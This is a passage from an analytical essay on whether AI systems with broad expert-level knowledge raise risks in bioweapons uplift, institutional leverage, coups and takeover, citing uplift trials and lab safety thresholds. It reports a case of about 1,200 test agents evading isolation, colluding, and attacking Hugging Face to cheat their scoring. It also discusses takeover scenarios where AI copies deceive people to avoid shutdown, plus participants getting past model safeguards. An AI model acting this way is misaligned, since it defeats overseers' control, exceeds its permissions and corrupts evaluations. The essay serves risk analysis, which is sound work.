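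Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, warn that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. On their scale of skills, basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological sciences in 2022, so basic laboratory competence is not rare. Their argument doesn't contradict the history of the Soviet programme, which needed skills at the difficult end of the scale, but it does mean that a single number for "hands-on work" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty.

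Chemistry has the same problem. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, note that results can depend on conditions that chemists rarely control or report, such as seasonal changes in the laboratory's air. Computing is different, because a model can write, run and correct a program without anyone doing physical work. The ceiling in the three-stage example therefore protects people from biological and chemical attacks much more than from purely digital ones. Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage.

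Automation may also weaken the hands-on barrier. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments on DNA. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its materials and fix some of its failures. Turner points out that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work there.

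### Ability and motive

Most people who could carry out a biological attack don't want to, and most people who want to commit mass murder couldn't carry one out. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, builds an argument on this observation:

1. Large-scale destruction takes both ability and motive.
2. Ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Somebody with the necessary skill is likely to have a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose.
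3. A sufficiently capable AI could give an unskilled person the abilities of an expert, without giving them the expert's reasons to behave well.
4. AI could therefore break the correlation, and somebody with both ability and motive would eventually carry out an attack.

Some invented numbers show how much the correlation between skill and motive matters. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of one billion want to commit mass murder, and one person in 10,000 has the skill to do it with a biological weapon. If skill and motive were unrelated, we would expect 0.1 people to have both. If the skill were ten times rarer among would-be murderers, we would expect only 0.01. Now suppose AI gives the skill to one person in 100, whatever their motives. The expected number with both rises from 0.01 to ten, a thousandfold increase. A factor of 100 comes from the skill becoming more common, and a factor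 of ten from the lost correlation.

The second premise is plausible, but the main evidence for it is that such attacks are rare. Amodei gives exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly 20 years before the FBI caught him, and the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the American anthrax letters of 2001. Skilled people with suspicious intentions may also be using AI already. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Their use of the models doesn't show that they wanted to build weapons, but they were not unskilled loners.

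Amodei thinks the best objection is that bad actors may not use the ability even if they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker and is hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months of patient work, which many disturbed people couldn't manage even with a model guiding them. Amodei accepts this and doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible. But he calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection", because terrorists with an ideology can be extremely patient, and one person with the motive is enough for an attack, even if the motive is rare.

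Amodei is writing about AI that exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields, but this argument also applies to much weaker systems. The AI only has to give a user the abilities of a good virologist. An AI that matches experts in every field can do this by definition, at least as far as advice can supply those abilities. An AI that knew only virology would also break the correlation between ability and motive. Breadth makes the problem worse by helping people who lack several skills at once, who are presumably most of the people with the motive.

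### What the tests have found

Models already do better than most experts in written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities.

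The experts' scores look surprisingly low. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the 107 questions that need no images, from a 279-question version of the test, and gives the experts' score as 21.1%. The format may be part of the reason, because people have to pick out every correct statement from a list. Someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time would get a five-statement question entirely right only 24% of the time. The experts also had to work alone, so the test compares a model with one person rather than with a laboratory.

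Zhang and colleagues then tested whether this knowledge helps novices. Fifty-seven people with little or no experience of complex biology worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

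The models often did even better on their own than the novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices weren't using them well. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study was small, only ten people did all the written tests, and none of the tasks involved hands-on work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to do hands-on laboratory work using either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They used a harmless virus, and nobody taught them how to do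 the tasks.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Of the 22 intermediate steps, they reached all but one more often than the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if novices learn manual skills best by watching others.

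The trial could have missed a real effect of the models. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The pooled range includes a doubling but not a tripling.

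A later reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on how much the participants' lack of manual skill explains their failures. Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials for one core task, only 29 used a combination of materials and method that could work. Many of the others had followed bad advice. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, and because only 12 succeeded, the hands-on work had looked like the main obstacle.

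This changes the apparent success rate for the hands-on part from 12 out of 56, or 21%, to 12 out of 29, or 41%. If everyone had received correct advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 60 would have finished, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, part of the apparent practical barrier was a lack of knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect more uplift in future trials.

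All of these participants were novices. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from one of the few public sources on skilled users, Anthropic's trial of its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. But no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of experts wrote the best one.

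The studies therefore answer different questions:

| Evidence | Skilled users | Later models | Joint tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Compares models with experts, but doesn't measure experts using models | Easy to repeat with each new model | One field |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts worked without models | Covers models up to mid-2025 | Two of eight sets needed programming as well as biology |
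| Hong and colleagues | No | Covers models up to August 2025 | Separate tasks in one field, never a whole project |
| Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Covers a model from November 2026 | Whole plans, but only on paper |

None of them measures whether a model can stand in for missing colleagues from other fields, which is what worries people most about breadth. Zhang and colleagues came closest by using tasks that combined biology with programming, but the participants already knew some Python.

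### Where Anthropic draws its lines

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. A model has *CB-1* capabilities if it could significantly help somebody with a basic technical background make or obtain a known type of weapon. It has *CB-2* capabilities if it could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

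The lower threshold, CB-1, is roughly about giving more people access to existing knowledge, and the higher one, CB-2, is about depth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places that model above CB-1 but below CB-2, because its weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. Anthropic had already placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1, and it judged the next version, Mythos 5.2, to be below CB-2 as well. In its trial, Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details were important.

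A true breadth-only system wouldn't have those weaknesses, and could do the intellectual work of the rare specialists that CB-2 is about. It would therefore cross the higher threshold without exceeding human depth in any field. Even a system no better than the best experts would add risk here, because very few people have that expertise and their scarcity is part of what keeps everyone safe.

*RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, records that the higher threshold once focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now applies to models that could substitute for world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from beginning to end. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made an ordinary team of experts ten times faster might meet the old description and not the new one. The participants' comments about Mythos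 5.2 suggest that large gains in speed are already common.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have put it above. He also doubts that this way of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. If each model is only slightly better than the last, it is easy to keep concluding that nothing important has changed.

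Anthropic's thresholds affect who can use what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and computer security, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. This is a limit on access to dangerous knowledge, and leaves the model's breadth as it was. (Developers could also try to remove the knowledge from the training data.)

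Such safeguards work only until a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because users can then train the safeguards away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that nobody can recall a published model. They cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. If a similar delay still applies, then once a company's model reaches its threshold, everyone else has a limited time to prepare for the same abilities without safeguards.

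Some of that preparation has begun. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking for more safeguards against AI-assisted biological weapons. In October the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab to strengthen the country's defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab has up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. Amodei supports such defences and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. But he expects little from defence alone, because a disease spreads by itself, while people have to organise vaccines and treatments.

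### Testing one field at a time

Most of these tests cover a single field. Anthropic reports its biological and chemical tests separately from its hacking tests, and approves users in the two areas through separate schemes. In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that safety testing is fragmented, with gaps between the risks that different tests cover. Their solution is a much larger set of tests, with 94 categories of risk. That fills many of the gaps, but a model could still get 94 separate scores without anyone testing what it can do with two kinds of expertise together.

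The three-stage plan shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a company tests each stage separately and raises the alarm if a model makes success at that stage at least five times as likely. A model that raises the chance of success at one stage from 0.1 to 0.5 fails the test, although it makes the whole plan only five times as likely to succeed. Another model triples the chance at every stage, to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.15. It passes all three tests, but the chance of completing the plan rises from 0.0005 to 0.0135, which is 27 times as high.

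The complaint is weaker when a model does badly at something essential. If a plan requires expert biology, and a test shows that the model gives no useful help with biology, then excellent chemistry and programming can't raise the group's chance at the biological stage above the original 0.1. Good single-field tests can therefore rule out a lot of joint risk when they show no uplift in an essential field, but they are much less reassuring when they show moderate uplift in every field, as one would expect with a broad system.

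Companies do assess risks across fields to some extent. The two CB thresholds combine chemistry with biology, and a trial that asks for a complete plan covers every field the plan needs. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessments, mentions that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was good at combining knowledge from different domains. But that general remark doesn't measure how much the combination adds.

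Expert surveys have the opposite problem, because they combine so much that it is hard to tell where the danger lies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 above 10%, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. But a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack would count as much as a plague. The estimates are also opinions, not observed rates.

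A better test could use a harmless task that needs all three fields, such as designing a device that detects bacteria in drinking water. Researchers could compare biologists working alone, biologists with a model, teams of a biologist, a chemist and a programmer, and the same teams with a model. If biologists with a model did about as well as unaided teams, the model's breadth would be making up for the missing colleagues. If the model also made the full teams much better, it would be adding something else, such as speed or depth. The result might not carry over exactly to weapons, where secrecy and dangerous materials add difficulties, but the test would measure the part of the risk that single-field tests leave out.

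## Leverage that no single expert has

Most projects that need many kinds of expertise are legal and harmless, and people form teams to carry them out, but a breadth-only system doesn't need a team. If teams are slow, quarrelsome and hard to assemble, the system, or whoever controls it, could have an advantage in business, law and politics as well as in making weapons. The size of that advantage depends on how much money, time and effort a team takes, and on what a team provides besides expertise.

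### What a team costs

A company that wants to build a desalination plant might need ten specialists, including a membrane chemist, a marine biologist, a planning lawyer and someone who can arrange a loan. It has to find them first, and if it knows nothing about membranes, it may struggle to judge whether a chemist who sounds confident is any good.

The specialists then have to explain things to each other. A group of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten specialists have 45 pairs who may need to talk. One system with all ten kinds of expertise doesn't need these conversations. A manager can reduce their number by relaying messages, but will relay only what seems important. The lawyer might know that the permit forbids releasing brine while fish are spawning, and the chemist might know that the membranes need flushing at that time of year. Neither has an obvious reason to mention it.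 A system with both kinds of expertise could detect the conflict while drawing up the design.

Specialists also want different things. The chemist may prefer a new design that would make a good paper, while the person arranging the loan wants the most conventional design on the market.

The experts can also refuse to take part, or report what they see. Suppose the company decides to hide evidence that the plant is poisoning fish, and each of the ten experts has an independent 10% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that nobody does is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If one AI system does all the work and has the same 10% chance of reporting, the chance that the regulator isn't told is 90%. Ten copies of one model would be no better than one if they all made the same choice.

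The same independence helps a team catch mistakes. If three reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a design flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. Three copies of a model with the same blind spot will still miss it 30% of the time. So some of the effort a team puts into arguing and explaining helps it catch mistakes, and a company that replaced its team with one system would lose that benefit.

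### The burden of knowledge

People accept the drawbacks of teamwork partly because nobody can learn everything. Jones (2009) calls this problem the "burden of knowledge". As knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but either reduces what one person can achieve alone, so they rely more on teams.

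Jones tested this on a large set of inventor records. Each decade, the age at which people first patented an invention rose by about 0.6 years, the chance that an inventor would switch fields between patents fell by about 6%, and the average team grew by about 17%.

An AI system would carry much less of this burden. If each of ten specialists takes 25 years to educate, the team needs 250 years of education, and society has to repeat it for their replacements when they retire. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it. But these trends only show that inventors increasingly work in teams. They don't measure how much inventors lose by working that way, so we can't use them to estimate how much a broad system would gain by avoiding that loss.

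The burden may also be lighter than it sounds. *Against the Burden of Knowledge* points out that a new discovery often replaces older knowledge completely, so people may need less education. A phone designer, for example, doesn't have to master vacuum tubes. The essay also disputes that specialisation necessarily slows innovation, since it doesn't usually take the form of a larger team working on one paper. A biologist can buy a microscope without talking to the person who designed the lens. Where people can buy the results of someone else's expertise, most of those 45 conversations are unnecessary.

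### Speed, numbers and quality

A team also has ten people's working hours, which breadth doesn't supply. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* separates three ways in which a system could far exceed people:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, vastly exceeds that of anything that exists today.
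- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent.

A single breadth-only copy running at human speed is none of these. It has no extra speed and no colleagues, and it thinks no better than the best expert in each field. It comes closest to the third kind. Bostrom notes that some problems may be impossible to divide among many minds, so a quality superintelligence might solve them when a collective one couldn't. A small example would be a problem that requires someone to think about membranes and planning law at the same time. But being good at such problems falls far short of being much more intelligent than people.

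Numbers could be dangerous even without greater intelligence. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AI systems might attack humanity and asks whether they could win. The argument runs as follows:

1. Somebody builds an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training the AI takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year.
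3. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run on less computing power, so their numbers could reach billions.
4. Each copy might have the skills of a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader, so together they could acquire resources on the scale of the human economy.
5. A population that large and that skilled could defeat humanity if its members worked together to do so.

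Round numbers show where a figure like several hundred million comes from. If training takes $C$ operations and one copy needs $c$ operations per second, the same computers could run

$$N=\frac{C}{c\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}$$

copies for a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. With $C=10^{30}$ and $c=10^{14}$, $N$ is about 317 million. Karnofsky compares the workforce in the argument to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, or more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces.

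Karnofsky argues that the copies might avoid being switched off by recruiting human allies to rent servers and property for them, or by pretending to do their normal work. This is plausible if the copies already agree on their goal, which Karnofsky openly assumes. But Cohen and Hutter would point out that a good imitator of engineers and traders would mostly do engineering and trading. Karnofsky's argument is therefore about what the copies could do, and gives no reason to expect them to attack.

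Breadth matters to the argument only through the first premise. Three hundred million copies of a tax lawyer could complete everyone's tax return but couldn't build a drone. A million copies of each of 300 specialists could build one, and would be about as dangerous as 300 million generalists. The generalists would be easier to move between jobs and easier to produce, because a developer would have to train one model instead of 300.

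### Four cases

Another hypothetical project, which needs 100 years of expert work divided equally among ten fields, separates the effects of breadth and numbers. Every copy works at the speed of a human expert. When 100 broad copies work together, each spends 10% of its time dividing up and checking the work. Narrow copies spend 30%, because they also have to explain their own fields to each other.

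| Workers | Time to finish | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow copy | Never (it finishes its own tenth in 10 years) | No expertise in nine of the fields |
| One broad copy | 100 years | Too much work |
| 100 narrow copies, ten in each field | About 1.4 years | Explaining across fields |
| 100 broad copies | About 1.1 years | Dividing up the work |

A single broad copy, with expertise in every field, can complete a project that a single narrow copy can't, though very slowly. Adding 99 more broad copies makes the project 90 times faster. But once there are enough narrow copies to cover every field, making them all broad saves only about four months.

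Breadth therefore matters most to someone who can run only a few copies. A government or large company that can run thousands could get most of the same result from specialised systems.

The example exaggerates how much numbers matter for tasks that need a lot of expertise but not much work. A legal and financial plan for taking over a rival company might need two weeks from each of ten specialists. One broad copy could finish it in 20 weeks, and in practice much sooner, since current models write far faster than people. The 30% figure also depends on the narrow copies asking each other the right questions. If none of them connected two related findings, as nobody connected the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome before Swanson, more time for explanations wouldn't help.

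### A coup with fewer people

Planning a seizure of power is another task where expertise may count for more than working hours. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country:

1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technical experts.
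2. Those people can refuse, and the risk that they will refuse deters or defeats many attempts.
3. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do much of their work.
4. If the systems obey whoever is trying to seize power, that protection disappears.

An AI that matches experts in every field can replace only some of the people a leader needs. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs constitutional lawyers to find a pretext, security specialists to watch opponents and media experts to sell the story. The AI could advise on all three tasks, so the president could plan with fewer people who might object or talk to a journalist.

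The president also needs people to issue the orders and enforce them, and more expertise wouldn't supply them. The leaders of the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, who had plenty of specialists to advise them. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. To replace those troops, the plotters would have needed large numbers of obedient machines that could use force. Even simple drones would do that job better than a chatbot with expert knowledge in every field.

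Even in the planning stage, breadth is only useful to the president if the system cooperates. A system that knew every field but refused to help overturn an election would be less useful than a few narrow systems that agreed to help. Davidson and colleagues emphasise three risk factors: AI systems that are loyal to a particular leader, loyalties secretly built into a system, and one group's exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. All three could apply to a narrow system too. The remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose, such as training systems to refuse to assist with coups and auditing them for hidden loyalties, also don't limit a system's breadth.

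An AI can also be disloyal to the leader it serves. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* points out that a leader who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use people to control it. The leader might get rid of the officials who could have refused an order, and then have nobody left to help if the AI refuses one.

### What expertise can't replace

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that human power comes from individual ability. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge other people have accumulated, and from the trade, communication and institutions that connect him to them.

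A breadth-only system starts with much of the accumulated knowledge, so it is far ahead of Alice. But it doesn't automatically get the rest of what Bob has. What it can do depends on whether people let it own property, sign contracts or hold a job. Grace also notes that if AI systems work without wages, the profits go to their owners, so the systems may gain little power from being useful. This reassures me about a system acting on its own, but it also strengthens the owner's position.

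Large achievements also take a lot of labour. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people for several years, and as Grace points out, it still took years with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system that matched the project's best physicist, chemist and engineer could have replaced a few brilliant people and some of the coordination between them, but the project would still have needed its factories and their workers.

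The team argument also applies to contests, because the system's opponents may have broad expertise too. Together, a large bank's lawyers, accountants and security staff know about as much as a breadth-only system, so the system has little advantage over the bank. It has a much larger advantage over a tenant or a small charity, because they can't afford ten specialists. So breadth gives leverage mainly over individuals and small organisations, at least until they get similar systems.

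They probably would. Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, since a tool that makes an agent more capable may do the same for a person. A tenant who can consult an AI that matches experts in every field also has ten specialists. Grace allows that an agent might keep some advantages over a person with a tool, for instance because it can consider the final goal at every step. But she expects the difference to be small for large, important tasks, where people have time to use their tools properly.

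Equal access wouldn't help in Karnofsky's scenario, because a balance of power between companies and governments is little protection if their AI systems would all cooperate against people. That balance offers more protection when the systems stay loyal to rival owners. It weakens if one owner has a system that nobody else can use, which is why exclusive access matters so much for coups.

Another reply is that specialists gain from focus. Someone who studies membranes for 30 years usually knows more about them than someone who divides those years among ten subjects. A breadth-only system doesn't have this handicap, because by definition it matches the experts in every field. But a developer with a fixed budget might get a model that is better at chemistry by training it only on chemistry. If specialised models surpass the best human experts, a system that only matches those experts will be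 worse than the specialised model in each field, and its breadth will be useful mainly for work that combines fields.

Finally, some steps need more than thought. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. In a simple case with strong bottlenecks, every task has to be done, one after another. If AI takes over a share $s$ of the work and does it $k$ times as fast as people, the whole project goes

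$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

times as fast. With $s=0.8$ and $k=10$, that is about 3.6 times. Even if the AI's share took no time at all, the project could go only five times as fast, because people would still have to do the remaining fifth.

Breadth raises $s$, since a broad system can take over tasks in more fields. Speed raises $k$, and so do extra copies when they can divide the work. A single copy working at human speed has a $k$ of 1, so the project goes no faster however many fields the copy covers. Such a copy helps only by doing work that nobody else was available to do, or by avoiding the overhead of a team.

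Legal authority is another kind of bottleneck. A system can draft a planning permit in seconds, but the permit has no legal force until an official signs it. The official might be careless or take a bribe. Karnofsky expects AI systems to look for human allies through means such as threats and promises. But persuading officials takes money, secrets or charm, and a system that is no better than the best human negotiator will sometimes fail. The bottleneck disappears if governments let AI systems approve permits.

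### Twelve hundred agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how a large group of AI agents worked together without permission in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

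The case is good evidence that the number of agents matters. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Part of the reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A lone agent that failed this way would have no other agents to use what it learned.

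The group also had many of a human team's problems. A group of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs, and the agents avoided most one-to-one conversations by posting messages where everyone could read them. Some agents took on assigning work, and the group developed rules for sharing equipment, but agents still duplicated each other's work and sometimes got into conflicts. During the period METR studied, they never found the general method of cheating they wanted, and METR found it hard to tell how much their cooperation helped and how much it distracted them.

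Very few agents refused to join the attack. Of the 533 that were already active in the group, over 90% took part, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR also describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. A human conspiracy of that size would almost certainly have contained more people who objected. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single model, so their behaviour fits the concern that copies tend to make the same choice. They also shared the mistaken belief that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up.

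These agents were trained partly with reinforcement learning, so their willingness to cheat is weak evidence of what a system trained only to copy people would do.

The incident can't show what breadth contributed, either. All the agents had cybersecurity tasks, and there was no comparison group of narrower agents. The agents divided the attack into specialised jobs, but those jobs all belonged to one field. A group of models that knew only computer security might have done just as well.

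One detail does suggest an indirect advantage of breadth. The agents often understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, and METR suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, a project in ten fields would run more smoothly with copies of one broad model than with ten specialised models, which would have less in common. But the copies would also share the same blind spots.

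## Whether the limit can be kept or tightened

A developer whose system matches the best expert in every field can keep training it, and the most useful further training would take it past those experts. The limit therefore lasts only if the developer chooses to stop there or someone else forces them to.

### How an imitator gets past the people it copied

Reinforcement learning rewards results instead of accurate prediction. The model gets a problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y$, and a person or a program gives the attempt a reward $r(x,y)$, such as 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward:

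$$E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Unlike the formula for imitation, this one doesn't include words that a human author chose, so the score can keep rising after the model has overtaken the best person.

A reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. If each attempt has a chance $p$ of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. For 500 attempts, this is 99.3% when $p$ is 1%, but only 0.05% when $p$ is one in a million, which leaves training with almost no successes to reinforce. Rewarding a success raises $p$ for similar problems, which brings harder ones within reach. Breadth helps because a model that has read about every field can try a method from probability theory on a geometry problem, and only one such attempt needs to work.

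Searching ahead can also make a system better than the people it learned from. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo was built. A network first learned to imitate moves from human games, then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The rewarded version won more than 80% of its games against the version that only imitated. The finished program also examined many possible continuations before each move. AlphaGo's successor trained on the results of its own searches, so each round of training started from a stronger player.

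A language model could in principle run the same loop in writing. It could write out a Go position, consider the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each (196 positions in all), and correct its first estimate of who is winning. Training on the corrected estimate would make its later first estimates better.

Repeated self-correction works outside games too. Suppose a model checks its own answer again and again. Each check has a chance $c$ of repairing a wrong answer and a chance $d$ of spoiling a right one. After many rounds, the share of wrong answers settles at

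$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.05, about 9% of answers end up wrong, even if 40% of the first drafts were wrong. But if $c$ and $d$ are both 0.1, half end up wrong, which is worse than the first drafts. Self-correction therefore depends on how well the model recognises mistakes. A human expert can revise in the same way, but can't make 200 revisions in an afternoon. If the developer then trains the model on its final drafts, the improvement becomes permanent.

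All of these methods need a reliable way to tell a better answer from a worse one. A Go program can count the points at the end of the game, but nobody has an equivalent way to score foreign policy.

### Where the leading models are already ahead

Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, because a program called Lean can verify every step of a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a Lean version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In November, AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. That same month, OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly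 LP!*, 2026).

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which take more patience than insight to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

A breadth-only system could have produced some of these proofs if they only required connecting two known results from different areas, as Swanson connected the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's. It is hard to believe that this was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians from many areas had worked on for over 160 years. The leading models have more depth than any human mathematician in at least some parts of the subject.

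Software is also fairly easy to check. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. A long time horizon doesn't by itself show depth, since a skilled person could do the same task in 27 hours. But the models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

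The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anything from about 12 to 62. Everyday work also seems to be harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

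Models do much worse at work that takes judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but says that tasks with hard-to-check answers may not have had the same speedup. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

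Research on AI itself lies somewhere in between, because a training method is easy to score but hard to invent. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

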